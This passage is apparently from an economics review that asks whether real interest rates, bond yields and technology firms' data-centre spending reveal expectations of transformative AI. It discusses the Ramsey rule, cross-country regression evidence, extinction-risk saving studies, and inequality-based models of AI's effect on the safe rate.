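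The objection is stronger when applied to how people actually behave, but the evidence on this is thin. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on extinction risk and interest rates, so they rely on studies of risks to individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few papers also found that people who thought nuclear war likely during the Cold War saved less, though Chow and colleagues see severe limitations in them. In all these cases, people responded to changes in life expectancy as the theory predicts. But someone who expects to die early can still save to leave money to their children. Extinction would remove that reason to save,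 so the risk of it could have a larger effect on saving.

### What technology companies' spending implies

Bond yields suggest modest expectations for AI, but the companies building data centres are spending as if they expect a great deal from it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this spending to infer what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle must believe about AI. The five companies' combined investment rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and the paper projects $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027.

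The method assumes that companies do not knowingly waste money. If a quarter of the companies' capital wears out each year and the $155 billion only replaced it, they had about $620 billion of capital in 2022. Now suppose AI becomes x times as productive, so that the companies want x times as much capital. They first have to replace what wore out and build the addition, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Their total spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, so:

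620 × (0.25 + x − 1 + 0.75x) = 2,452

This gives an x of about 2.7, so to justify their spending, the companies must believe that AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. The result does not depend on the return investors require, but it does depend on how quickly capital wears out. If capital wore out at 20% a year instead of 25%, x would be about 2.5.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030.

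| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Rise in GDP due to AI | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

For the years after 2030, they turn to share prices. In May 2026 the dividend yield on large American shares was 1.06%. If shareholders want a real return of roughly 8% (the 2.7% yield on 30-year TIPS plus 5% for risk), they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. To produce that growth, booms of this size would need a 4% chance of arriving each year. The 7% is probably too high, since companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, which the dividend yield leaves out.

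The spending reflects what managers believe, and they may be mistaken. The Wachters give the example of the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for customers who did not arrive in time. Competing companies may also build too much in total, because each hopes to take most of the market. When the Wachters repeated the calculation for each company separately, the required gain ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Managers could also be too cautious, in which case the true gain is larger than the spending implies.

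### Whether both signals can be right

The spending and the bond yields conflict less than they seem to. The spending alone implies only the first boom, which adds 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8% a year, too little to detect in bond yields. The larger figures in the table come from the 50% chances, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and did not infer from companies' spending. Even with two further booms, AI adds an average of 8.3% a year to growth up to 2030, far less than the 30% that Chow and colleagues have in mind. Bond traders and data-centre builders could therefore agree about AI's prospects without expecting transformative AI in that sense.

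They could even agree on much more growth than that. In the Wachters' model, people have an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1, but their risk aversion is set separately. The next table gives the rates in an economy made up entirely of the AI sector, with a 4% chance each year of a boom that nearly doubles consumption.

| Risk aversion | Safe rate without AI | Safe rate with AI | Extra return on shares without AI | Extra return on shares with AI |
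|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 0.12% | 1.84% |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.39% | 3.53% |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.92% | 4.51% |

In the first row, which uses the same preferences as Chow and colleagues, the safe rate rises by about two percentage points. With risk aversion at 3, the value the Wachters prefer, it rises by only half a point. A cautious household cares most about the years without a boom, when a safe bond is as useful as before. Shares do best during a boom, when the household needs money least, so it wants a higher return for holding them.

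Government bond yields could rise even less than the safe rate does, because faster growth makes public debt easier to repay. The Wachters estimate that two extra percentage points of growth could lower the yield by 0.2 to 0.4 points by making a US default less likely.

In every row, shareholders want a total return (the safe rate plus the extra return) of about 4.0% without AI and 7.7% with it. Risk aversion only determines how much of the increase appears in the safe rate. For companies that sell shares to pay for data centres, the cost of capital would therefore rise by the same 3.7 points whether the safe rate rose by two points or hardly at all.

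## Evidence on whether expected growth raises real interest rates

According to the Ramsey rule, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real interest rate by θ points, other things being equal. If real rates do not respond to expected growth in practice, low rates are not evidence that investors doubt a boom. Several economists have found a weak or even negative relationship in historical data. Chow and colleagues found a positive relationship in long-term rates, although it is smaller than most estimates of θ imply.

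### Studies that found little or nothing

Andrews and Farboodi summarise four studies as finding a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates. Hamilton and colleagues (2016), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, studied the inflation-adjusted federal funds rate, the very short-term rate that the Fed controls. Lunsford and West (2019) studied safe real rates in the United States, and Borio and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Low for So Long?*, studied real rates over the long term. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) went back furthest, using long-term real rates from 1311 to 2022.

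The Ramsey rule seems to fit the long-run record especially poorly. In earlier archival work, Schmelzing found that real rates had declined steadily over the centuries, even though the industrial revolution made growth roughly ten times faster. If growth rose from 0.2% to 2% a year and θ was 1, then under the rule, real rates should have risen by 1.8 percentage points.

Chow and colleagues mention two forces that could have hidden such a rise. People may have become more patient, which would lower ρ, and governments may have become less likely to default. Schmelzing's real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, for example, probably because lenders feared default. Both explanations are plausible, but without separate measurements of patience and default risk, they could account for almost any path of interest rates.

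### How short-term rates can hide the link

High real rates slow growth in the short run, while fast growth raises real rates in the long run, so a researcher who mixes the two can miss the long-run link. Suppose θ is 1 and ρ is zero, and people expect growth of 1% in the first decade and 3% in the second. The real rate then averages 1% in the first decade and 3% in the second. In half the years of each decade, the central bank holds the rate one point above its average, which lowers growth by a point. In the other half, it holds the rate one point below its average, which raises growth by a point. Over the full twenty years, the correlation between growth and the real rate is zero.

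| Years | Growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| First decade, tight policy | 0% | 2% |
| First decade, loose policy | 2% | 0% |
| Second decade, tight policy | 2% | 4% |
| Second decade, loose policy | 4% | 2% |

The yearly figures have a correlation of exactly zero, even though the Ramsey rule holds perfectly between the two decades. A 10-year bond yield would come much closer to the decade's average, because buyers look beyond the central bank's current policy.

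Using realised growth in place of expected growth can also understate the effect on real rates, because households save less before a boom only if they see it coming. If half of the variation in later growth is a surprise, comparing real rates with realised growth will give only about half the true slope.

Estimating real rates also requires an estimate of expected inflation, because most historical bonds were not indexed to inflation. Chow and colleagues criticise Lunsford and West, among others, for estimating expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, American inflation was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the following year. For a bond with a nominal yield of 4.5%, the real rate is 0.8% using the first figure and 1.8% using the second. Errors like this make the relationship with growth harder to see, but they bias the slope only if they are related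 to growth, so poor measurement of inflation is not enough to explain a weak or negative relationship.

### The cross-country study

Chow and colleagues measured real rates in two ways. They used yields on inflation-linked bonds from up to 14 countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil and Japan, and they also subtracted surveyed inflation expectations from ordinary 10-year yields. The surveys come from Consensus Economics, a company that collects professional forecasts, and cover 89 countries over about 30 years. They also supply the study's forecasts of GDP and consumption growth over the next ten years. The surveys were twice a year before 2014 and have been quarterly since.

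The following table comes from the November 2023 draft, which was marked preliminary and has since been revised. Each entry is the difference in the real rate, in percentage points, when expected growth is one point higher. Standard errors are in brackets, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

| Comparison | Forecast used | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
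|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | GDP | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.19 (0.04) |
| Levels | Consumption | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.04) |
| Change since the previous survey | GDP | 0.99 (0.26) | 0.42 (0.12) |
| Change since the previous survey | Consumption | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.23 (0.09) |
| Change over two years | GDP | 0.41 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.16) |
| Change over two years | Consumption | 0.44 (0.15) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| Change over five years | GDP | 0.40 (0.18) | 0.89 (0.22) |
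| Change over five years | Consumption | 0.63 (0.14) | 0.82 (0.21) |

Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. The economists trust the results for changes more than those for levels, because a constant error in measuring a country's real rate cancels out in the changes. The twelve coefficients for changes average 0.53.

However, expected growth explains little of the movement in real rates, and Chow and colleagues accept that many other factors affect them. Expected growth accounts for between 1% and 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, with the best fit for consumption growth over five years. It accounts for 21% to 27% of the variation in the level of real rates among inflation-linked bonds, but only 1% in the larger sample of ordinary bonds.

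If the simple Ramsey rule held and nothing else affected rates, the coefficient would equal θ. An average of 0.53 would then mean an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of almost 2, compared with the 0.3 to 0.4 that Havranek found for households that own assets. The economists put little weight on the exact number, and there are good reasons to think it is too low. Forecasters' views are an imperfect measure of what bond buyers expect, which pushes the coefficient towards zero. Foreign lending also limits the rise in rates when only one country expects faster growth, so a worldwide acceleration could have a larger effect.

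### How much the coefficients can bear

The draft's adjustment for default risk could make the relationship look stronger than it is. The adjustment uses the price of insurance against default, which is available for 62 countries. Suppose this insurance costs 1% of the loan per year and lenders would recover 60% of their money after a default. Since lenders would lose only 40%, that price implies a default probability of about 2.5% a year. The draft describes subtracting this probability from the yield, although lenders need only about one extra percentage point of yield to cover their expected losses.

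This matters because default fears usually rise when growth prospects worsen. If a crisis raised both the insurance price and a country's bond yield by one point, the safe rate would not have changed, but the calculation would show it falling by about 1.5 points. Lower expected growth would then appear to have reduced the real rate. Chow and colleagues report that the relationship between expected growth and real rates stays positive and significant when they subtract only the price of insurance, so this error is unlikely to explain the whole relationship.

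The standard errors may also be too small. They account for persistence in rates and forecasts over time, but the draft does not describe any adjustment for countries moving together. Real rates rose almost everywhere in 2022, for example, so that year's observations from dozens of countries are not independent. The five-year comparisons also overlap, so consecutive observations share much of the same data.

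The regressions also do not show that expected growth causes the change in rates. An ageing population, for example, could lower both growth forecasts and real rates by reducing the workforce and increasing saving for retirement. The economists planned to address this by using news of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth without otherwise affecting interest rates. They state in the 2023 draft that announcements of new patents increase both later growth and real rates, but give no estimates and mark the section "In progress". *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* claims a causal effect in its December 2024 abstract, but Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version more cautiously, as finding that real rates are positively correlated with both expected and realised growth.

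### Real rates and later growth

The January 2023 essay by Chow and colleagues included a simpler comparison of real yields with the growth that followed. The 2023 paper repeats it for the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In the 10-year data, a country with a real yield one percentage point higher went on to grow roughly one percentage point faster per year. The fitted line predicts annual growth of 2.6% in the United States and 0.7% in Britain over the decade after 2022, based on yields at the end of that year, though the economists say that this takes the line "far too seriously".

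Caution about these charts is justified because they contain very little independent information. American data begin in 1999, so by the end of 2022 only four year-end yields had a full 20 years of subsequent growth to compare them with. Any two of those 20-year periods share at least 17 years. British data begin in the 1980s but still don't span two separate 20-year periods.

Other evidence from recent decades also suggests that expected growth raises real interest rates, but it is inconclusive. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, economists attribute the fall in the neutral rate before 2020 partly to slower productivity growth, but also to ageing, cheaper capital goods and heavy saving in emerging economies. Rachel's model estimates how much each of these simultaneous trends contributed, but it relies on economic theory to do so and therefore does not independently test that theory.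 PIMCO, an investment manager, notes that some observers cite the late 1990s, when American productivity growth and estimates of the neutral rate rose together. However, that is a single episode, and bond yields have tended to fall around releases of major AI models.

### What the reconciliation leaves unexplained

Chow and colleagues argue that earlier results differ because short-term rates and poor measures of expected inflation hide a relationship that is visible in long-term rates and surveys. This probably explains part of the disagreement, especially for work on the federal funds rate. It is less convincing for Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, who also used long-term rates. Mismeasured inflation, default risk or a gradual change in patience would have to explain their results.

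The larger sample in the 2023 draft is also a problem for this account. It uses 10-year yields and surveyed expectations, which should make the relationship easy to see, yet an extra percentage point of expected growth is associated with a real rate only 0.19 points higher. Chow and colleagues attribute this weak relationship to default and inflation risk in emerging economies, which make up much of the sample. If they are right, better data on those risks should bring the estimate closer to the 0.60 from inflation-linked bonds.

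The relationship may also be stronger in recent decades than it was before. Inflation-linked bonds are too new to show whether it held in earlier periods, such as the nineteenth century. Real rates were also falling for most of the time these bonds have existed, and two series that both drift downwards will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The regressions on changes reduce this problem and still give positive coefficients, so shared trends are unlikely to explain the whole relationship.

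### Saving by people who expect to die early

The effect of extinction risk on interest rates is harder to test because nobody has observed a population respond to a known change in that risk. The available studies look at individuals. The earlier examples of AIDS treatment and Huntington's disease suggest that people invest less in the future when they expect a shorter life, but illness and treatment can also change a person's earning capacity.

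An experiment in Malawi by Ciancio and colleagues (2020), described by Chow and colleagues, avoids this difficulty. The researchers gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people then saved more by investing in crops and livestock. This study is the closest of the studies to the mechanism in the theory because people's beliefs about their health changed while their health stayed the same.

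In the United States, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people pessimistic about their survival save a smaller share of their income. The difference remains after accounting for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background, although pessimists may also differ in ways not captured by a survey.

Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) studied a sharp fall in deaths in childbirth across Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953. Each additional year of life expectancy led to about 3% more years of education. Education is an investment in the future, but it does not directly supply funds to the bond market, so the result cannot be converted into an effect on interest rates.

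A longer life also gives people a reason to save that is unrelated to extinction, since somebody who expects to live to 90 instead of 80 may have ten more years of retirement to pay for. Longer retirements are one of the trends that lowered the neutral rate in Rachel's model. How strongly people respond to a longer life is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a chance that everyone will die in a given year.

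Studies of the Cold War examine a threat closer to human extinction, but their results are difficult to use. Russett and Slemrod (1993) surveyed 431 Americans in 1990 about nuclear war and their saving. Slemrod (1982) and Russett, Cowden and colleagues (1994) compared the American private saving rate over time with opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, which a group of scientists uses to show how close the world is to catastrophe. Slemrod (1990) compared national saving rates and fear of nuclear war across 19 rich countries in the 1980s.

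Chow and colleagues describe these studies' findings inconsistently. In their January 2023 essay, they wrote that people who feared nuclear war saved less. In their November 2023 draft, they wrote that greater fear went with more saving in the American studies but less saving in the comparison of countries. Some of the confusion may come from the Doomsday Clock, which counts the minutes to midnight, so a higher reading means less danger. If saving rose with the number of minutes, people saved more when they felt safer.

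The theory does not clearly predict either result, because many people might survive a nuclear war. Someone who expected to die would save less, while someone who expected to survive in a ruined economy might save more. Even a reliable estimate of the effect of nuclear fear would therefore combine these two opposing responses, and only the first applies to extinction.

### From ordinary growth to 30% growth

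The coefficients come from data in which growth of 10% a year is rare. The next table shows how much the real rate would rise if the same relationship held at much faster growth.

| Assumed slope | Growth rises from 2% to 5% | From 2% to 10% | From 2% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (ordinary bonds, levels) | 0.6 points | 1.5 points | 5 points |
| 0.56 (inflation-linked bonds, average for changes) | 1.7 points | 4.5 points | 16 points |
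| 0.99 (highest estimate) | 3 points | 8 points | 28 points |
| 2 (Ramsey rule with θ = 2) | 6 points | 16 points | 56 points |

The estimates differ by a few percentage points at most for growth of 5%, but for growth of 30% they differ enough to change what can be inferred from a low real rate. The GDP regression for levels in the larger sample predicts a real rate of only 3.7% in a country that expects 30% growth, less than a percentage point above the 30-year American real yield in March 2026. That prediction is not credible, but the data cannot refute it because they include nothing close to 30% growth.

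The regressions on changes require even more extrapolation. To avoid distortions from volatile periods, Chow and colleagues dropped observations in which the 10-year GDP growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. With those observations included, the coefficients remain positive and mostly significant. But the main estimates for consecutive surveys measure how bond markets respond to small revisions, and a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would be at least 56 times as large as any of them.

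Fast growth in the past also happened under different conditions. Countries that grew by nearly 10% a year, such as China, were catching up with richer countries and could adopt existing technology. AI would have to speed up growth at the frontier, where there is no richer country to copy and nobody can be sure how long the boom will last. That uncertainty could keep safe rates low, as in Wachter and Wachter's model.

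Chow and colleagues think that an acceleration to 30% growth would outweigh everything else that affects real rates. A slope of 0.56 implies that rates would rise by about 16 percentage points, far more than ageing or changes in government borrowing have moved them, while a slope of 0.19 implies a rise of about five points, which other forces could partly conceal. The argument from low rates is therefore strongest if many people confidently expect explosive growth and the true slope is closer to the estimates from inflation-linked bonds than to those from the larger sample.

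## Who gains from AI and who prices the bonds

Fast growth raises the real interest rate only if the people who buy bonds expect to share in it. The Ramsey rule assumes they do, because its representative household receives everything the economy produces. But AI might enrich shareholders in AI companies while many other people lose their wages, and anyone who expects that loss has good reason to save.

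The yield on a bond depends on its marginal buyers, the people who would hold a little more if the yield rose slightly. It depends on how much they expect to consume, which may have little to do with how fast the economy grows. Someone who owns no bonds because they expect to become very rich has no further influence on the yield unless they can borrow.

### When inequality affects the rate

Suppose workers as a group earn 50 now and expect 30 in thirty years, while owners of capital earn 50 now and expect 150. Total income rises from 100 to 180. Nobody is impatient, θ is 1, and goods can't be stored. The owners want to borrow against their future income, and the workers want to save. If they can trade freely, the workers lend 16.7, consumption grows by 80% in both groups, and the interest rate is 80% over the period. A representative household with the same total income would produce the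 same rate, so inequality alone doesn't affect the interest rate in this example.

It starts to matter when lenders don't trust the owners to repay. The next table shows the interest rate at which the workers want to lend only as much as the owners can borrow.

| Most the owners can borrow | Real rate over 30 years | Real rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −40% | −1.7% |
| 5 | −25% | −1.0% |
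| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| No limit | 80% | 2.0% |

The economy grows by 80% in every row. An economist who saw a rate of zero and applied the Ramsey rule would wrongly conclude that nobody expected growth. At that rate, a company with proper security to offer lenders could profitably borrow from worried workers to build any data centre with a positive return.

Inequality can also lower the rate if people can't insure themselves against AI. Suppose workers and owners consume the same amount today, θ is 2, and there is a 4% chance that AI arrives next year, which would halve workers' consumption and double owners'. If AI doesn't arrive, their consumption stays the same. An extra dollar after AI arrives would be worth four times as much as today to a worker and a quarter as much to an owner. Workers would accept a one-year bond at −10.7%, while owners would require 3.1%. A representative household,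 whose consumption would rise by 25% if AI arrived, would require 1.5%.

Workers could protect themselves by buying AI shares from the owners. If they bought enough, both groups would be 25% richer when AI arrived, and the safe rate would return to 1.5%. Fear of AI therefore lowers the safe rate only to the extent that the people who fear it don't own shares in it. Many could buy shares through an ordinary share fund, but people without savings could not.

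In practice, the marginal buyer of bonds may be a pension fund or a foreign central bank that follows rules about what to hold. Its decisions may not closely reflect anyone's expected consumption, which would weaken the link between AI and bond yields in either direction.

### Growth of 11% with a safe rate near zero

In 2026, the economist Caleb Maresca built a model with different kinds of households. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* gives its main results. In the model, AI can automate most human labour, and the gains go to the owners of risky assets. In the baseline calibration, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return that shareholders expect over the safe rate, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

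These numbers are far from what the Ramsey rule predicts. With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, growth of 11% implies a real rate of 23%. If growth follows a bell curve, uncertainty alone would bring that rate down to zero only if annual consumption growth had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points, where two would be more normal. A zero rate is much easier to explain if the people who buy bonds don't receive the growth. With the same ρ and θ and no uncertainty, the rate would be zero if bond buyers' consumption shrank by 0.5% a year.

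Risk without inequality can hold the safe rate down, but probably not that far. In Wachter and Wachter's model, where everyone shares in the booms, expected long-run growth is about 7% and the safe rate still rises by half a percentage point.

The safe interest rate can be somewhat below the growth rate without AI. In *Asset Pricing in a Low Rate Environment*, Azinovic, Cole and Kubler (2023) modelled an economy in which households differ in how they can trade assets and face both individual and economy-wide risks. Their model could match average interest rates 2 to 3.5 percentage points below average growth, together with the high return that investors demand for taking risk. Maresca's gap of 11 points is several times larger, so it depends on AI changing who receives income or how much risk investors bear.

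The increase in the equity premium is harder to account for than the fall in the safe rate. *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026), which studies how interest-rate changes affect investors' willingness to take risk, gives a formula for the economy's effective risk aversion:

effective risk aversion = 1 / (sum of each group's share of wealth ÷ its risk aversion)

*Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* finds that moving wealth to people who tolerate risk makes the economy as a whole more tolerant of it. Suppose bold investors have a risk aversion of 2 and cautious ones 10. If each group owns half the wealth, the economy's effective risk aversion is 3.3. If AI enriches the bold investors until they own 80%, effective risk aversion falls to 2.4. With the amount of risk unchanged, the equity premium would fall by more than a quarter.

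For the premium to rise from 6% to 20% despite such a shift, the amount of risk would have to grow nearly fivefold. This is possible if AI determines who ends up with most of the world's income. A model of this kind therefore produces such a large rise only if AI is very risky for shareholders as well as profitable. If the winners tolerate risk well and the risk grows only moderately, the premium will rise much less.

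Maresca also finds that AI lowers bond yields at every maturity, but only slightly, even when businesses adopt AI very quickly. A simple calculation helps explain why the effect can be so small. Take the 30-year bond from the earlier example, which yields 3% without AI, and suppose there is a 20% chance that the safe rate falls to zero from year 15. The bond is worth $63.76 if that happens and $40.66 if it doesn't, so it sells for $45.28 and yields 2.6%. A 20% chance of explosive growth shared by everyone would instead raise the yield to 3.7%. Either change would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market.

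The paper concludes that economists should be cautious about using long-term yields to infer what markets expect from AI. That caution is justified for economies where the gains go to a minority. But the paper does not show that investors expect a boom despite current yields, since a yield of 2.6% is also compatible with investors who have never thought about AI.

A company that builds data centres may not be able to raise money cheaply. If the safe rate starts at 2%, shareholders' expected return rises from 8% to over 20%. A chip that loses a fifth of its value each year would then cost at least 40% of its price per year to use, up from 28%. Borrowing at the safe rate wouldn't solve the problem. If perfectly safe debt financed half of a data centre, shareholders would put up only half the money but bear all the risk, so they would want a return of 40% instead of 20%.

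So in this model government bond yields no longer act as a brake on investment, but the brake is stronger than before for any project as risky as the average share. This result depends on the assumption that people who buy safe bonds receive none of the gains from AI. Projects with dependable revenue, such as a power station whose customers have signed long contracts, could still benefit from the low safe rate.

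### Owners who save more as they get richer

AI could also lower the real rate by moving income to people who save a lot. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, divides the economy into workers, who own nothing and spend their wages, and capital owners, who value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. The richer the owners are, the lower the return at which they are willing to hold on to their wealth. Once the economy has settled down, the real rate is:

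r = ρ / (1 + κW)

W is the owners' wealth, and κ measures how much they value wealth in itself. (Caballero's symbol for κ is θ, and smoothing strength in his model is always 1.) The rate equals ρ at any level of wealth if κ is zero, but falls as the owners get richer if κ is positive.

AI makes the owners of capital richer by doing tasks that workers used to do. Companies can split additional capital between machines and AI labour to operate them, so the return on capital stays level over some range while the owners' wealth keeps growing. The return falls again once AI reaches a limit set by data, computing power or companies' ability to organise it.

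Because the return stays level while the cost of funds falls, the same economy can settle at more than one equilibrium. The following table comes from solving the model with the parameters Caballero uses for his charts. He describes them as illustrative, so the table's numbers are not forecasts.

| State of the economy | Capital | Wages | Workers' share of income | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
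| No AI in use | 100 | 100 | 67% | 3.0% |
| Threshold | 111 | 101 | 65% | 2.9% |
| AI used to its limit | 131 | 103 | 62% | 2.6% |

The economy can stay in the top or bottom row indefinitely. The middle row is unstable, and the economy cannot reach the bottom row until it has built roughly as much capital as the middle row shows. If owners did not value wealth for its own sake, the rate would be 7%, and the economy could settle only in a state without AI.

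In this model, wages rise even though the workers' share of income falls, because companies install ordinary capital alongside the AI. Workers therefore have no reason to fear AI, unlike the worker in the insurance example above, and they own no bonds anyway. The lower rate comes entirely from the owners' saving.

The cheap funds arrive too late to pay for the boom. Rational investors who start in the top row will stay there. A high price for capital is justified only if high payouts or further price gains follow at every later date, and no path from the top row provides them. To reach the bottom row, investors have to overestimate the return on capital for a while. Their optimism raises the price of existing capital, which makes it worthwhile to build more.

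The optimism also raises the interest rate, because owners think they can earn more by postponing consumption. With the same illustrative parameters, a rise of about 3% in the price of capital makes the capital stock grow by 1.3% a year. At that pace the economy would take about eight years to reach the threshold. Workers don't save, so the owners have to halve their consumption to pay for all of this investment.

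In the model, the boom fails if investors' optimism fades before the economy crosses the threshold. Prices then crash and the economy returns to where it began. Investors gradually learn that the extra return they expected isn't there, and how fast they learn matters as much as how optimistic they were at first. Suppose one group begins by expecting an extra 6% a year but learns quickly, and after ten years expects only 1%. Another group begins at 3% but learns slowly, and after ten years still expects 2%. The second group may carry the economy over the threshold when the first would not.

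In a May 2026 draft, Caballero argued that the owners' extra saving helps justify high share prices during the boom, so the boom can be rational as long as investors' beliefs remain coordinated. By June he had replaced the coordinated beliefs with mistaken optimism. His latest abstract keeps the same order of events, with a higher real rate during construction and a lower one at the end.

Consumption smoothing therefore restrains investment at full strength during the boom, when owners have to consume less to pay for it. Later the effect reverses, because building more AI capital lowers the cost of funds. With Caballero's illustrative numbers, though, the whole reversal amounts to less than half a percentage point, which would hardly change what a company pays to use a chip.

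The result depends on rich people accepting lower returns as they get richer. Moll and colleagues modelled households that can lose their fortunes at any time, and found that a shift of income towards capital raises the return that savers demand. Very rich people plausibly spend a small fraction of their wealth, but the result also requires them or their heirs to keep saving for decades.

### Competing for a share of AI labour

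In Maresca's 2025 model, the fear of losing labour income makes everybody save. Each household's share of the AI labour that replaces human work depends on how its capital compares with the average when AI arrives:

share of AI labour ∝ (household's capital / average capital)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. At 2 it gets 21% more, and at 4 it gets 46% more. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can get more only if others get less.

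A bond gives its owner no claim on AI labour, so it has to pay enough interest to make up for that. This is why the interest rate differs from the ordinary return on capital.

A rough calculation with Maresca's parameters shows why the claim is so valuable. After AI arrives, households reinvest about as much as their capital earns, so they live mostly on the income from AI labour. A household with 1% more capital when AI arrives can therefore consume about 1% more forever. With θ at 1 and future well-being discounted by 1% a year, this gain is worth nearly as much as an extra year of today's consumption.

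The cost of getting it is much smaller. Capital is initially worth nearly seven years of output, and households that save 80% of their income consume only 20% of output, so adding 1% to their capital costs them about a third of a year's consumption. If AI arrives next year, the benefit is almost three times the cost, so each percentage point of yearly probability adds nearly three points to the return on owning capital. At a probability of 2.5%, the claim on AI labour is worth about 7% a year. Adding an ordinary return of 2.8% gives a bond rate of roughly 10%, close to Maresca's result with Cotra's forecast.

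The gap between the two returns then widens. If households saved 80% of output for five years, the capital stock would grow by about half, and its ordinary return would fall from 2.8% to 1.9%. If the probability of AI stayed the same, the value of the claim would fall more slowly than that return, because each household would still want to get ahead of the others. But none would succeed, because they start with equal wealth and save equally. After years of saving more than they needed to, they would all have an average share of AI labour.

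A manager who compared the bond rate with the ordinary return on a new factory would cancel the project. The shareholders would still want it to go ahead, because they want to own as much capital as possible when AI arrives. In this case, heavy investment causes the high interest rate. People still prefer smooth consumption, but competition to own capital outweighs that preference.

The next table shows real rates in the first year for different values of λ, using the forecasts from Cotra and Metaculus.

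| λ | One year, Cotra | 30 years, Cotra | One year, Metaculus | 30 years, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Most of the effect comes from the step between 0 and 1, so whether wealth determines people's shares matters more than how strongly. Without competition, the prospect of growth raises the 30-year rate and leaves the one-year rate almost unchanged. Competition raises both, and under the Metaculus forecast, which gives AI a higher chance of arriving soon, the one-year rate rises above the 30-year rate. A one-year real rate of 10% or more would be easy to notice.

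In this model, the brake on investment becomes an incentive to invest. Households want more of every kind of capital, not just compute, because a house counts as much as a data centre when the AI labour is shared out. If only the owners of AI companies received AI labour, people would presumably buy shares in those companies and neglect housing. Maresca's model excludes that possibility because it has only one kind of capital.

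### Why one economist's two models disagree

The high bond rate in the 2025 model depends on bonds not counting towards a household's share of AI labour. If they did count, bonds and capital would carry the same claim and pay the same return. Households would save as much as before, with the same expectations of growth and the same fear of losing work, but their saving would push the one-year rate below 3% instead of up to 10%.

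Somebody who holds Treasury bonds when AI arrives can sell them and buy shares in AI companies, so the assumption that bonds carry no claim on the gains from AI is too strong. It is still partly right, because the price of those shares will probably have jumped by then, and the bondholder will get fewer of them than somebody who bought earlier.

The models also differ in who gains from AI. Everyone in the 2025 model owns the same amount of capital, so everyone receives an average share of AI labour and becomes richer when AI arrives. By then, an extra dollar from a bond is worth little to them. In the 2026 model, the gains go to the owners of risky assets, and a household without them may badly need its bonds. After AI arrives, rates in the 2025 model settle at about 35% because everyone's consumption is growing by around 30% a year. In the 2026 model, the safe rate is close to zero while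 the economy grows by 11%.

The models agree more about capital than about bonds. In the 2025 model, the return on capital looks lower than the bond rate only because it excludes the AI labour. A 2.5% chance of receiving that labour has an expected value of about 23% a year, but households value it at only about 7% because it would come when they are already rich. Adding the 23% raises the expected return on capital to around 26%, about 16 points above the bond rate. That gap is fairly close to the premium of over 20% in the 2026 model.

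A worker who fears AI might therefore push the safe rate up by selling bonds to buy shares, as the 2025 model implies, or push it down by buying bonds because they don't trust shares or can't afford to lose money on them. Real workers surely do both, and neither model includes enough variety to show which response is larger.

The 2025 result also depends on nearly everybody believing in transformative AI. Maresca notes that the forecasts he uses come from people who follow AI closely, and that the average household probably expects little to change. If only a few people believed the forecasts, they could borrow from everyone else at about 3% to buy capital. The rate wouldn't approach 10% until the believers had borrowed so much that they became the marginal buyers, and they would probably run out of collateral long before that.

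Expectations about government policy could matter as much as beliefs about AI. Setting λ to 0 in the 2025 model is like assuming that the government will give every household an equal amount of AI labour. The saving rate then starts below zero instead of at around 80%, and the 30-year rate starts at 7.2% with Cotra's forecast or 5.7% with the Metaculus forecast, instead of at about 12%. In an economy like the 2026 model's, a credible promise to share the gains would raise the safe rate, since bond buyers would no longer need to protect themselves against losing out. In both cases people would save less, so expected redistribution would strengthen the brake on AI investment, which the fear of losing out had weakened.

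## Precautionary saving, new goods and habits as reasons for low rates

Even if everyone expected an equal share of the gains from AI, real rates might not rise before a boom. People might save because they fear that AI will ruin them, or because they expect it to bring new things worth buying. They might care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours, or they might not look ahead at all. Some of these behaviours would also make AI cheaper to finance, while others would only make bond yields a worse guide to what investors expect.

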